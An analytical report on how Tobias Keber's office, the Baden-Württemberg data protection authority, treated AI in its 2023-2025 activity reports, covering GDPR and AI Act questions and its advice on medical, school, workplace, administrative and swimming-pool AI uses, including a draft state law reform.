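# Artificial intelligence in Tobias Keber's annual reports as data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg

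## What are these reports, and how did the place of AI in them change?

Baden-Württemberg, a state of about 11.3 million people in south-western Germany, has a commissioner who supervises how companies and public bodies there handle personal data. The German abbreviation LfDI ("state commissioner for data protection and freedom of information") refers to both the commissioner and the office in Stuttgart. Tobias Keber, previously a university professor, has held the post since July 2023.

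Article 59 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires every data protection authority in the EU to publish a yearly account of its work, which German authorities call an activity report. Under Keber, the office has published three, for 2023, 2024 and 2025. In those years ChatGPT and similar systems reached schools, companies and government offices, and the EU's first general law on AI came into force.

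The reports are the office's account of its own work. Its staff choose the cases and describe the advice they gave, without input from the people they advised. The reports are therefore good evidence of what the office thought and wanted, but much weaker evidence of whether its advice changed anything.

### The office and its powers

When Ruth Leuze, then the commissioner, presented the first report in 1980, she supervised only public bodies, and the interior ministry supervised the private sector. In March 2010 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Germany's supervisory structure did not meet European requirements. In 2011 the state made the commissioner responsible for the private sector as well, as Keber recounts in the foreword to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025). The office is a supreme state authority, so no ministry stands above it, and Article 52 of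 the GDPR guarantees its independence, though it depends on the state parliament for its staff positions.

The commissioner's office oversees data protection in a state with around 480,000 companies, 86,000 associations, 4,500 schools, 1,101 towns and municipalities, 35 rural districts and many other institutions, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024). Keber concludes from a January 2024 ruling of the EU Court of Justice that the GDPR in principle binds the state parliament too.

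The office's main tools are handling complaints from people who think someone has misused their data, giving advice, carrying out inspections and imposing fines. Article 57 of the GDPR lists 22 tasks for the office, including informing the public and monitoring new technology. Keber reads this list as unranked. In his first review he rejected the idea that advice and public outreach should, in case of doubt, give way to a "core business" of enforcement. His view matters for AI because most of the AI work he and his staff describe is advice.

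### The two laws

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and governs any processing of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Whoever processes such data needs a legal basis, for example the person's consent, a contract or a legitimate interest. Under Article 5, they must also use the data only for a stated purpose, collect and keep no more than that purpose requires, and make sure the data are correct. Article 35 requires a written risk analysis, called an impact assessment, before high-risk processing.

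The GDPR does not define AI, and the office has never considered that a gap. In 2023 it said that the rules apply to all processing of personal data, with no exception for AI. For a chatbot, they cover the data used to train it, whatever users type in about themselves or other people, and any personal data in the answers.

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, works differently. It regulates AI systems as products, bans some uses outright and takes effect in stages. Since 2 February 2025 the banned practices have been unlawful, and the companies and authorities that provide or operate AI systems have had to make sure their staff know enough about them. The act also requires regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which developers can build and test AI systems. (That duty happens to sit in Article 57 of the AI Act, which has nothing to do with Article 57 of the GDPR.)

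The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, so a system that processes personal data may have to satisfy both. How the two fit together was still unclear when Keber wrote his review of 2024. He listed several open questions:

- How does the AI Act's requirement of human oversight relate to the GDPR's rule on automated decisions?
- How far does the AI Act itself permit the processing of personal data?
- Can the risk assessments under the two laws share work?
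- Do their transparency duties differ?

The office was taking part in discussions of these points in working groups of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's data protection authorities coordinate. There was a separate, more political dispute over which German authorities should supervise compliance with the AI Act.

### From a subsection to a chapter

LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2022* (2022), the last report before Keber took office, provides a baseline. Jan Wacke, who ran the office in the months between Stefan Brink's departure and Keber's arrival, issued it in December 2022. AI had one subsection of about seven pages in the opening chapter on digitalisation, under the heading "Taking on topics of the future", and there were short entries further back on an AI theme week and a draft EU law on liability for AI. In his foreword, Wacke discussed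 at some length the pandemic, which had dominated the office's work in 2020 and 2021. He also called AI a "fascinating technology" and said the theme week had looked at its opportunities and risks for people's freedoms.

A year later, AI had its own chapter, which fills pages 23 to 38 of the roughly 120-page 39th report, "Shaping the future with data protection", published in January 2024. ChatGPT was a major reason. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot, from processing the data of people in Italy. It objected to too little transparency, no recognisable legal basis for the training, no guarantee that the data were correct and too little protection for minors. The ban ended after OpenAI made changes, but the examination continued. The EDPB set up a task force on ChatGPT, and the DSK, the conference of Germany's federal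 and state data protection authorities, worked on the subject in an AI task force. The office supported both and put its own questions to OpenAI.

The office supervised AI somewhat less than the chapter's sixteen pages suggest. Two of the eight parts describe cases on which the office advised, a school chatbot and diagnostic software for a radiology practice, and one presents its discussion paper on legal bases for AI. Three recount a business summit, a panel debate and the second AI theme week, and these fill about half the chapter, counting posters and photographs. The other two are the account of ChatGPT and an opening argument, where the office comes closest to giving a general view of AI.

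### The argument about explainability

The playful heading of that argument runs from A for "Ach je" (oh dear), a comparison with the atomic bomb, through P for Prometheus to Z for *Zentralisierung* (centralisation). The comparison came from the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a national newspaper, in May 2023. LfDI Baden-Württemberg writes that time will tell whether it is right, but grants that the potential of generative AI is impressive.

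It then turns to existing legal requirements. Generative AI is highly complex. It consists of a very large number of coupled connections, and its output does not follow from its input in simple proportion. The office argues that people can therefore hardly explain how such a system reaches a result. An authority or company that uses one to make a decision about a citizen cannot clearly state the grounds for that decision.

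The office supports this with a June 2022 ruling of the EU Court of Justice on the processing of airline passenger data (case C-817/19). The court held that the opacity typical of AI can make it impossible to tell why a program flagged a passenger as a match. The office also cites a 2020 judgment from The Hague about an AI application for detecting welfare fraud.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to contest the decision, state their own view and have a human step in. The office concludes from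 this that the reasons for an AI decision must be traceable, because otherwise nobody can present the decision transparently and a court cannot judge it.

That last step is the office's own inference, since Article 22, which the chapter reprints in full, does not expressly require anyone to give reasons. The inference is sensible, because someone refused a loan by a bank's software will struggle to dispute the decision without knowing what it was based on.

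The bigger limitation is the word "solely" in Article 22. As worded, the article does not cover a system that only prepares a decision that a human then really makes, and many uses of AI in offices are of this kind. The argument is therefore strongest for fully automated decisions, which the commissioner's office itself introduces with the words "at least". The office also pointed to a December 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice on automated decisions involving the credit agency Schufa, and expected it to have consequences for AI.

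The law requires traceable reasons, but by the office's own description, the technology can hardly provide them. The office uses the "Promethean gap", the distance between imperfect humans and their ever more perfect machines, to say that models are transparent only as far as people can understand them. It writes that it is up to society as a whole to decide how much traceability an AI decision needs. Article 22 and the bans in the draft AI Act already set some limits, while the same draft would have permitted certain processing in the public interest, for instance for public security, public health or critical infrastructure.

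The office did not conclude here that nobody should ever use an opaque model for such decisions, although the same premises could support that conclusion. Its advice on medical software in the same chapter is firmer.

The letter Z covers calls to centralise GDPR enforcement for AI. The office defended the federal structure, arguing that it keeps authorities close to the bodies they advise.

### AI in the reports for 2024 and 2025

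The 40th report, published in February 2025, no longer has an AI chapter, but AI is more prominent in it than before. Keber had introduced a personal review, "From the commissioner's desk", near the end of the 2023 report. In the 40th report he moved it to the front, and it opens with the AI Act. Much of pages 9 to 16 is about AI: the joint positions of the German authorities, the office's own guidance, the legal basis for AI in public administration, and F13, a text assistant that the state developed for its civil servants. These pages also contain a passage on public bodies using TikTok and a defence of data protection against the charge that it is mere bureaucracy.

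Part of the new material is about coordination. In May 2024 the DSK published guidance on choosing, introducing and using AI applications. In November it set up a permanent working group on AI, which Baden-Württemberg co-chairs with Rhineland-Palatinate.

The title of the 40th report, "Einfach machen", can mean both "just do it" and "make it simple". The report has two large parts, one on themes that concern the whole office and one with cases from the departments, and each article starts with a label naming the Article 57 task it belongs to. By then AI was evidently part of several departments' ordinary work, since the AI cases are spread across them. AI in swimming pools comes under the department for internal affairs, video surveillance and transport, AI in schools under the education department, and AI tools in business under the private-sector department.

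LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *41. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* is titled "Protecting people – shaping technology" and largely follows the same structure, now in seven numbered chapters. Keber's review is now a chronicle of the year. AI comes up repeatedly in it, alongside data transfers to the United States, health data and a fine against TikTok. Keber notes the first stages of the AI Act, a court case over Meta's plan to train AI on its European users' data, and two new pieces of DSK guidance. One covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method in which a language model receives passages from chosen documents before it answers. The chapter on coordination in Germany and Europe returns to the working group and the RAG guidance.

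In the 2025 report's chapter on the departments' cases, however, no heading mentions AI, whereas four did in 2024. Headings are a crude measure, since a case about digital administration or video surveillance can involve AI even if its heading doesn't mention it. Keber also writes that his office again focused strongly on advice about AI in 2025, especially in education and health. Still, the report's emphasis seems to have shifted from single cases towards joint guidance and legislation.

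The tone on the law also changed. Looking back on 2023, Keber wrote that the GDPR "is fit for the future". In his review of 2025, he took the Meta case as a sign that Europe urgently needs to discuss changing its data and digital law to address AI and platforms. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", which would amend both the GDPR and the AI Act. Keber was noncommittal about whether it would simplify anything. In December the DSK proposed its own reforms of the GDPR and stressed the need for legal bases for developing and operating AI, but insisted that the GDPR's rules on transparency and individual rights must hold for AI. The authorities kept their basic position of 2023 but no longer thought the existing text was enough.

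### Which risks the office discusses

The dangers these pages describe are almost all to the people whose data a system processes or about whom it produces a result. One is that data leak to outside providers, who then use them for their own purposes. Another is false output. F13 draws on a database of administrative documents partly to keep the model from inventing answers. A third danger is opacity, the subject of the 2023 argument.

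At the AI theme week in October 2023, two researchers, Carsten Orwat and Paola Lopez, discussed whether bias is built into machine learning, which recognises patterns and so tends to sort people into types. Both cited applications that courts had struck down, in which developers had combined personal characteristics with other data, such as a home address with a statistical rate of reoffending. The speakers and the audience disagreed about what to do about bias, and the office recorded their views without taking a side.

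The 2023 chapter and Keber's reviews of 2024 and 2025 do not discuss the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system, or other extreme risks. The closest they come is the atomic bomb comparison and a remark on ChatGPT. The office writes that assessments of the chatbot range from a "babbling parrot" to the threshold of the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, and adds that existing data protection law applies here too. When Keber uses the phrase "loss of control" in the 2024 review, he means control over data. He requires F13 to run on infrastructure controlled by the state so that no data flow to third parties.

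The office's mandate explains most of this, because its powers apply to personal data, but it may not explain all of it. Keber finds in Article 57 of the GDPR a "duty of foresight", which requires the office to consider what new technology means for society as a whole. That would leave room to mention larger dangers. He does not say whether he thinks they are remote or someone else's job.

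## What did the office tell companies and medical practices that use AI?

A company or medical practice needs a legal basis for putting personal data into an AI system. In 2023 this was hard to establish because the AI Act was unfinished and the GDPR had no rules written specifically for AI. Many organisations were already using the new tools or considering them, and the office decided that they could not wait for the legislators.

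### The discussion paper

On 7 November 2023 the office published a discussion paper on the legal bases for AI under data protection law. Its central question is when and how an organisation may process personal data to train or use an AI system. The office's working definition of AI includes every machine learning system, so the paper also covers much older and more routine software than chatbots.

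Training an AI model and using it need separate justifications because they often involve different people's data. People whose data trained a model may never have heard of the company that later uses it. The company itself usually enters data about its own customers, patients or staff. A contract with a customer might justify using that customer's data in a finished system, but it can hardly justify training on strangers' data.

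The paper covers the legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR, the stricter conditions in Article 9 for health data and other sensitive data, and the special position of public bodies. The office pays most attention to legitimate interest. This ground lets an organisation use data it needs for its own or someone else's legitimate purpose, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned outweigh that purpose. It doesn't require consent, which makes it attractive to companies that want to train models on the data of millions of people. But its wording is so open that a company can't be sure in advance how an authority or a court would weigh the interests.

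The LfDI Baden-Württemberg admits that, as a state authority, it found it hard to release a paper that looked unfinished and had not been through many rounds of expert review. It invited comments until 1 February 2024 and discussed the paper with up to 400 people at a hybrid event, where more than 330 online participants overloaded the livestream. The office also published an English version because specialists abroad were reading the paper with translation software.

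The office thanks its critics for their comments, and its 2024 report links to a detailed response by the law firm Scheja und Partner, but the office describes the revision without repeating or answering any objections. Apart from that response, the changes are the only clue to what the critics cared about.

Version 2.0 followed on 17 October 2024. The office distinguished more sharply between the stages of processing where the stage makes a legal difference. It extensively rewrote the part on legitimate interest and worked out, for two current examples, which features of AI matter when an organisation weighs the interests. It also added a section on schools and expanded the discussion of whether an AI system itself contains personal data, which matters because a person can demand deletion from a model only if the model holds data about them.

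The paper is fairly narrow, as the office's own index to guidance on AI and data protection shows. The index, called ONKIDA, is a table showing which guidance documents deal with each of ten GDPR requirements, and on which pages. The November 2025 version, which LfDI Baden-Württemberg reprints, covers thirteen documents, including texts from the EDPB, the DSK and the French, Austrian and British authorities. For its own paper, the office lists about twenty pages on the legal grounds in Article 6, but none on the accuracy of data, people's right to see their data, or impact assessments. A company can therefore use the paper to work out whether it may use an AI system, but needs other guidance for much of what it then has to do. The office finds that the authorities interpret the law in very similar ways, which should make their advice easier to combine.

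### A radiology practice

In the most detailed example of the office's advice, from 2023, a radiology practice asked how it could lawfully use AI software that helps with diagnosis. A service provider supplied the software and processed the patients' data under a processing agreement, the contract the GDPR requires when one organisation handles data on behalf of another. The practice remained responsible for the data.

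LfDI Baden-Württemberg lists five sets of questions that the practice had to answer. In short:

1. Does the practice use the software under a processing agreement?
2. How does it inform patients about the software, and does it explain what the software does?
3. Has it examined the legal basis separately for the training data, the training and the use of the software?
4. Does the practice or the provider reuse patients' data to improve the model? If so, have patients been told, and is there a legal basis?
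5. Does the impact assessment deal with the particular risks of AI, and has the practice adapted its safeguards?

The impact assessment is the most demanding of these. The practice has to judge whether the training data, for example radiological findings, are properly categorised, up to date, representative and free of bias. It must also consider what harm a poor result could do to individual patients and to groups. A practice that buys its software depends on the provider's disclosures to answer most of this. The office does not say what a practice should do if the provider refuses to disclose the information.

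The practice had two possible legal bases for the diagnosis itself, the treatment contract and the patient's explicit consent. The contract would be enough if the doctor's duties under it included using AI. The office doubted that they did, because AI was not yet generally part of accepted medical practice and an ordinary treatment contract would therefore not automatically include it.

The office was stricter about using patients' data to improve the software. A treatment contract covers what the doctor needs to treat that patient, not improvements to the model for future patients. The provider normally can't rely on the processing agreement either, because improving its product is the provider's own purpose. The office concluded that this use would probably always require explicit consent. But consent only counts if patients know what they are agreeing to, so the doctor would have to explain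 software whose workings people can often hardly trace or predict. The office called this a challenge and offered no solution.

Decisions about medical treatment can nearly always affect a patient seriously enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, so the doctor must make the final decision. The office inferred that the software must be at least minimally explainable, because a doctor who can't check a suggestion isn't really making the decision. It also saw a risk that once AI became standard in medicine, doctors might follow its suggestions more or less uncritically to avoid being sued.

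The danger seems real, but explainability may not always be the right remedy. A radiologist can often check a suspicious spot by looking at the image, without knowing how the software found it. Explanations matter more if the software predicts something the doctor can't see, such as how a disease will develop. The office did not say how much explainability is enough or how a practice could test for it.

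If AI becomes part of normal medical care, the treatment contract will cover it more easily, which may also weaken the office's argument for asking patients to consent to AI diagnosis. Doctors will be under more pressure to defer to the software, so protecting patients would depend more on the requirement that doctors can check its suggestions.

The office also expected encryption, pseudonymisation and anonymisation of the data, and procedures for monitoring the software and correcting errors during use. The office did not report whether the practice went ahead.

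### Companies and start-ups

The main company example in the 2024 report is an inquiry about an AI tool that records online meetings and transcribes them in real time, so that nobody has to take minutes. The office first looked at who is responsible for the data. That is generally whoever decides to use the tool at a meeting. The provider normally acts on their behalf and needs a processing agreement.

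As with the radiology software, an important question was whether the provider could use the data for its own purposes. The office said the agreement must not allow the provider to train its AI on the recordings. It added that a company should not rely on the contract alone, but should check whether the provider actually uses the data and, for instance, switch off any training mode. A provider that uses the data for its own purposes generally no longer counts as a mere processor, whatever the contract says, because that legal status depends on who actually has influence over the processing. The advice to check is sensible, although a small company may have no way of seeing what happens on a provider's servers.

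The company must also inform participants before the recording starts, preferably in the invitation. The office suggested an additional pop-up window that participants have to close. Closing it shows that they have had the chance to read the notice, but is not consent.

The company could consider legitimate interest or consent as the legal basis. Consent might be necessary if sensitive data come up, for example if a participant talks about their health. The office does not discuss the fact that nobody can know beforehand what people will mention in a meeting. A company that wants to be safe would have to ask everyone for consent in advance.

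Recording non-public speech without authorisation may also be an offence under section 201 of the German Criminal Code. The participants' consent, at least tacit or presumed, may therefore be necessary even if the GDPR would allow the recording on another ground. The office also recommended internal rules, clear responsibilities, staff training and regular audits.

The office gave start-ups more general help. In the 2023 report it announced that it would expand its advice to them, since founders often lack data protection expertise. It also raised the idea of opening a small branch in Ipai, an AI innovation park in Heilbronn, but by 2024 it wrote only that working with Ipai would be useful. That year it extended the offer of advice to small and medium-sized companies, which could ask about their own problems, such as how to handle customer data or when to delete it. Because its resources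 limited how much of this intensive advice it could give, the office also created a training series on the basics for small firms, the self-employed and start-ups.

Little of this was specifically about AI. The office argued that a young company saves money by considering data protection from the start, because the project is then easier to scale and legally safer. This is especially plausible for AI products, since removing personal data from a model after training is much harder than leaving it out. But the office gives no figures on how many companies it advised or what they changed as a result.

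### The announced inspections of AI at work

Employees are in a weaker position than customers because they can't easily refuse a system their employer has chosen. The law on their data was also unsettled. In March 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a Hesse state provision that closely resembled the general German rule on employee data. The office concluded that private employers could no longer rely on the German rule and generally had to use the GDPR's contract ground instead. The office was still waiting for the new employee data law that the federal government had promised.

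In its 2023 report, LfDI Baden-Württemberg announced that in 2024 it would look at AI in employment and carry out inspections, both in response to incidents and without a specific cause. This promise was firmer than most of what it wrote about AI in those years, because inspections without a specific cause can uncover problems that nobody has complained about.

No such inspection appears in the contents lists of the next two reports. The 2024 headings on employee data cover access to e-mails, private phone numbers, malware scanners and job applications. The 2025 headings include security checks on staff, fingerprint time clocks and employee surveys. The office may still have carried out the inspections and discussed them under a broader heading, but any result was less prominent than the announcement.

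### OpenAI and Meta

The office had less influence over the companies that build the largest models. It pursued its inquiry into ChatGPT mainly through the European and German task forces. The office's 2023 report lists the inquiry's questions: how OpenAI complies with the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, how it protects minors and sensitive data, how people can exercise their rights, and who is responsible when another company uses ChatGPT for its own purposes.

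The last question matters most to businesses in Baden-Württemberg, because it determines how much of the legal risk they bear. The 2023 report says OpenAI must answer the authorities' questions, but it contains no answers. In 2024, the European task force published a report on its work, which according to ONKIDA includes a questionnaire and a passage on whether a company may shift its responsibility onto the people whose data it processes.

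Meta planned to train AI on the data of European Facebook and Instagram users from 27 May 2025. It relied on legitimate interest rather than consent, and let users object. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop this, but the court rejected the application.

LfDI Baden-Württemberg writes that its discussion paper was important to the court's reasoning, along with an EDPB opinion on AI models and the EU Court of Justice's case law on the special treatment of search engines. If so, the paper's influence reached well beyond the local companies the office wrote it for. But this is the office's own assessment, and the office does not say which passages the court used or whether it agrees with how the court applied them. The decision meant that Meta could go ahead without asking users for consent.

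### Adding documents to a language model

Most organisations will never train a large model and have to use someone else's. The DSK's October 2025 guidance on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) covers what they can improve in that situation.

An ordinary chatbot sends the user's question straight to the language model, while a RAG system first searches a collection of the organisation's own documents. A separate model turns passages from these documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the system stores the lists in a database. The system converts the question in the same way, looks for passages with a similar meaning, and adds them to the question before the language model writes its answer.

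This makes invented answers less likely, because the model can draw on relevant text. If the system shows which passages it used, people can check the answer against them. The organisation can decide which documents to include, restrict access to them and delete them when necessary. In many cases it can also run the language model on its own computers, or use one trained on less data, so that people can extract less personal information from it.

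LfDI Baden-Württemberg, whose working group with the other German authorities prepared the guidance, also lists the limits. Poor or outdated documents still lead to poor answers. The language model remains as opaque as before, and a person's data is hard to delete from it. The system also creates a new risk, because it may combine personal data in the documents with what the model already contains about the same person, and so use the data for a purpose the organisation never intended.

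RAG also does not remedy a model's unlawful training, because it only changes what the already trained model receives as input. The office writes that such a model remains unlawful within a RAG system. The passage it quotes from the guidance is more cautious and says that the *training* would remain unlawful. The difference matters to a company that had no part in the training but needs to know whether it may use the model.

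According to the guidance, RAG can reduce some of the risks to the people concerned. If an organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest because those people's interests outweigh its own, it can examine whether using RAG would change that result. Only measures that go beyond existing legal requirements count, and the organisation has to assess each case individually. This flexibility is useful, but it brings back the uncertainty about legitimate interest that the office had tried to reduce with its discussion paper.

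### The call for new legal bases

On 12 December 2025, the DSK called on legislators to create new legal bases. A specific rule could spare companies some of the weighing of interests, and perhaps spare doctors from asking patients to consent to something that is very hard to explain. It would not make a model easier to understand or make it easier to delete a person's data from the model. This may be why the DSK did not want to loosen the rules on transparency and individual rights.

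The European Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It would also amend the ePrivacy Directive, which covers matters such as cookies, and the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products. In his review of 2025, Keber treated it as a proposal and expected many changes in the negotiations between the Commission, the member states' governments and the European Parliament. Until legislators agree on changes, companies and medical practices have to work with the existing legal grounds.

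## What did it say about AI in schools, public administration and the police?

Public bodies have fewer legal bases for processing personal data than companies do. Under the GDPR, they cannot rely on legitimate interest when they carry out their official tasks. Consent is often doubtful too, because pupils and citizens can hardly refuse a school or authority they have to deal with. Public bodies therefore usually need a law that permits the processing. Where no suitable law existed, Keber's office either advised keeping personal data out of the AI system or asked for a new law.

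### ChatGPT in the classroom

In 2023 the office advised the state's Centre for School Quality and Teacher Training on fAIrchat, an add-on that the centre was developing for the learning platform Moodle. The advice grew out of informal contact with the centre's trainers.

fAIrchat sits between the pupil and ChatGPT. A pupil types a question in Moodle, and the add-on passes it to OpenAI through a programming interface. Because the pupil never connects to OpenAI directly, the company receives no metadata, such as the internet address of the pupil's device. Under OpenAI's terms for the interface, it also does not use the data to develop or improve its products.

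The question itself still reaches OpenAI, including anything a pupil writes about their family or classmates. The rules for using fAIrchat therefore forbid personal data, and the teacher can read the pupils' questions afterwards. LfDI Baden-Württemberg considered classroom use defensible if the teacher

- explicitly tells pupils, in words they understand, not to enter personal data,
- can check their entries afterwards, and
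- actually does so, at least through spot checks that match the risk.

The last condition is sensible, since a rule that nobody checks would have little effect in a class of teenagers. But a later check can't retrieve what a pupil has already sent. It also means that teachers read what pupils ask a chatbot, which itself reduces the pupils' privacy. The office doesn't discuss this loss of privacy or say whether schools later met the conditions.

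### Marking and learning software

The 2024 report has a section headed with the question of whether AI is a legal risk or a duty for schools, and the section mostly discusses risk. The closest it comes to a duty is the AI Act's rule on staff knowledge of AI, which also applies to schools that use AI. LfDI Baden-Württemberg adds that this knowledge is an important learning goal for young people anyway.

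The office was most worried about using AI for marking. Article 22 of the GDPR rules out leaving an exam grade to AI alone. A problem remains even if a teacher confirms the AI's mark, because people tend to accept a computer's answer without checking it.

The AI Act also classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Under the timetable then in force, extensive duties were due to apply to them from August 2026, and the office advised schools to avoid such systems for that reason alone. It also warned against marking with a general-purpose model, because a school that gave the model this new purpose could legally become the provider of a high-risk system, with very extensive duties and the threat of heavy fines.

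Software that helps pupils learn without assessing them is much easier to justify, except for adaptive software that steers the learning process, which also counts as high-risk. The state's School Act allows adaptive systems only as technical support for a pupil's individual learning path. Teachers may not use the results for grades and have to assess the pupil's performance another way.

The office said schools should never use a system that trains on its users' personal data. It saw no reliable technical way to let people see, correct or delete their data in such systems. It also said outside providers must not use the data for their own purposes or process them in countries without adequate protection.

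Because AI can intrude deeply on pupils' right to control their data, the office also thought schools generally need a specific law before using it, which would rule out many uses if applied strictly. The office was less strict about pure learning aids that process no personal data, which fits its earlier advice on fAIrchat. It offered schools training on this and repeatedly advised the education ministry, although its specialist schools team was disbanded at the end of 2024 when the funding ran out.

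### F13 and AI in public offices

In his review of 2024, Keber said public authorities may use AI only if no data goes to outside providers for their own use and the authority has a legal basis. He thought technology and contracts could often meet the first condition.

Section 4 of Baden-Württemberg's data protection act is a general clause that lets public bodies process the personal data they need for their tasks. It applies only if no more specific law does and the processing is not very intrusive. Keber wrote that processing often quickly becomes too intrusive for the clause to apply.

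Schleswig-Holstein had already passed a law on AI in public administration in 2022, and Hamburg's has applied since November 2024. Both laws also allow authorities to train AI on personal data if reaching their goal would otherwise be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In return, Schleswig-Holstein gives citizens a special right to object to the use of AI, while Hamburg adds no safeguards beyond the GDPR. Keber welcomed Baden-Württemberg's review of its own act.

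F13, the state's text assistant, shows how much an authority can achieve through design. Civil servants use it as a chatbot in a web browser to research state policy, summarise texts and draft official notes. It works like a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, drawing on a database of administrative documents.

The state does not train the language model on personal data from its administration. LfDI Baden-Württemberg points out that this makes people's rights much easier to respect, because the administration's data does not have to be deleted from the model. Deleting a document from the database is simple, but it does not remove any personal data left in the model from its original training.

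Keber describes F13 favourably but does not formally approve it. He says the two conditions also apply to F13, without naming the legal basis for each of its uses. He expects many AI applications to be only slightly intrusive, but wants authorities to assess each one and keep checking it as the technology changes. This seems right for F13, because summarising a policy paper is very different from summarising a citizen's file.

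In his review of 2025, Keber singled out another public project, MEDI:CUS, which is developing a cloud infrastructure for medical data. His office presents it as the outstanding example of its advice on AI in education and health, but mentions no requirements or result in the sentence that introduces it. The example is therefore evidence of demand for the office's advice, but not of its effect.

### Cameras over swimming pools

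In 2024 the office inspected two swimming pools that use AI to detect drowning. Cameras above the water send images to a server, where the AI looks for unusual movement patterns. If it finds one, it sends the lifeguards' smartwatches a warning that gives the pool and location. A lifeguard then goes to look and decides what to do.

The GDPR would not apply if the images were too blurred to identify anyone. But the AI needs fairly clear images to recognise movements, so the office generally treats them as personal data.

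The legal position depends on who runs the pool. If a town runs it directly, section 18 of the state data protection act covers video surveillance of publicly accessible spaces, but not evaluating the images with AI. LfDI Baden-Württemberg found that the state parliament had not yet created a legal basis for such evaluation. A private operator can normally rely on legitimate interest, and so can a public body that competes in the market through a separate company.

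This result is odd, because a child is in just as much danger in either pool and the cameras intrude on swimmers equally. The difference follows from the general rule that the state needs a law before it interferes with people's rights, but that rule gives swimmers little protection if a town can avoid it by transferring its pool to a company.

Even a private operator has to weigh the interests for each site, and possibly for each pool. Safety counts in favour of the system, especially where the water is more dangerous. But swimmers want to move about without being filmed, they wear very little, and they don't know what the AI does with their images.

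An operator can reduce the intrusion by running the system on its own servers and storing images only as long as necessary. The office also expects locked server rooms, restricted access and routine deletion. As with the radiology software, training the manufacturer's AI on the images needs a separate legal basis. Here, both the operator and the manufacturer need one.

The office doesn't report what it found at the two pools, who ran them or whether either had to change or switch off its system. This is a pity, because an inspection could have shown how the office applies these rules when safety is at stake. The office ends the entry by advising operators to consult their data protection officers before buying such an expensive system, and to ask the office if in doubt.

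### The reform of the state data protection act

In September 2025 the interior ministry sent the office a draft reform of the state data protection act that would add several new rules on AI. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Landesdatenschutzgesetzes und anderer Gesetze* (2025) is the office's 59-page opinion on the draft, dated 15 October and signed by Keber. It is much more specific than the annual reports because the office had to say which wording it would accept.

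The ministry argued that public administration needed AI to perform its tasks efficiently, to the necessary standard and without wasting resources. Section 3a of the draft therefore treated the use of AI as generally compatible with the purpose for which an authority originally collected the data.

The office rejected section 3a as a blanket permission. It argued that AI differs from ordinary office equipment, and that it matters a great deal whether an authority trains a system on its own data. In the office's view, a general clause can't replace weighing the interests in each case, so section 3a would work only for slightly intrusive uses, if at all. Section 4 already covers those uses, so the office concluded that the new rule would give authorities no advantage.

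It also doubted some of the ministry's reasoning. It asked why AI in public offices was indispensable to the state's economy, and whether AI saved resources given how much energy it uses.

The office's alternative was a system of staged approval:

1. Authorities would first have to test any AI that is more than slightly intrusive in a regulatory sandbox, usually with the office taking part.
2. If the test showed that the risk was no longer high, the government could approve that class of system through a regulation or administrative rule.
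3. If the risk remained high, parliament would have to pass a specific law.

The office wanted the same restriction for section 11a, which covers developing and training AI with personal data. It wanted training that is more than slightly intrusive to take place only in a sandbox.

The proposal would spare each authority from settling difficult legal questions alone, but it would be slower than the ministry's general clause and give the office a say in many more projects. Whether it is worth the delay depends largely on what counts as "slightly intrusive", which the opinion does not define. For example, the office would probably not consider section 3a sufficient for drowning detection at a municipal pool.

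#### Anonymous data, correction and deletion

The draft also allowed authorities to turn personal data into anonymous or synthetic data (artificial data that imitate real data) for the purpose of "data minimisation". The office objected that minimisation is a duty in all processing and can't be its purpose. Unless the draft named a real purpose, an authority could even anonymise citizens' data and sell them to software companies.

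The office wanted the power to cover only research and AI development. Authorities could then use personal data for these purposes only if anonymous or synthetic data were not enough. The office also wanted regular checks that anonymised sensitive data were still anonymous, because better technology can make it possible to identify people again.

Two other provisions restricted people's rights when AI made those rights hard to fulfil. The office was willing to compromise on the right to correction. It suggested allowing the restriction only if the authority could not do without that particular use of AI.

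LfDI Baden-Württemberg was stricter on deletion. The draft relied on filters, which can stop a system from showing certain data but leave them in the model. The office called a filter a temporary measure and wrote that if deletion is not practically possible, an authority cannot use the AI. Taken literally, this could rule out most large language models, including those behind assistants like F13, if they contain personal data. But the office accepted in the same opinion that a considerable public interest can justify storing data for longer, though only in individual cases or for certain classes of system, and high cost alone should not be enough.

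#### Automated decisions and courts

A change to the state's e-government act would have authorities test fully automated official decisions made with AI. The ministry pointed to existing safeguards, such as the rights to a hearing and to appeal, to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. The office replied that these do not deal with the particular dangers of automated processing.

The office also criticised the test for when such decisions would be allowed. The draft listed several conditions and presumed that the authority's interests prevailed if any one of them was met. The office questioned a trial period of two to five years without prompt, detailed regulation, and asked which risk assessments an authority would have to submit beforehand.

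The draft extended some of the AI rules to the courts' judicial work. The office doubted that the state could do this, because federal law largely governs court procedure. But it claimed the right to supervise trials of AI in courts. The GDPR exempts judicial work from the office's supervision to protect judges' independence, but the office argued that testing software does not threaten that independence.

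The office had commented on an earlier version in June, and the ministry made changes in response. In its October opinion, the office was satisfied with the ministry's explanation of what it meant by synthetic data, but not with the added purpose of data minimisation.

### Cameras and police data analysis

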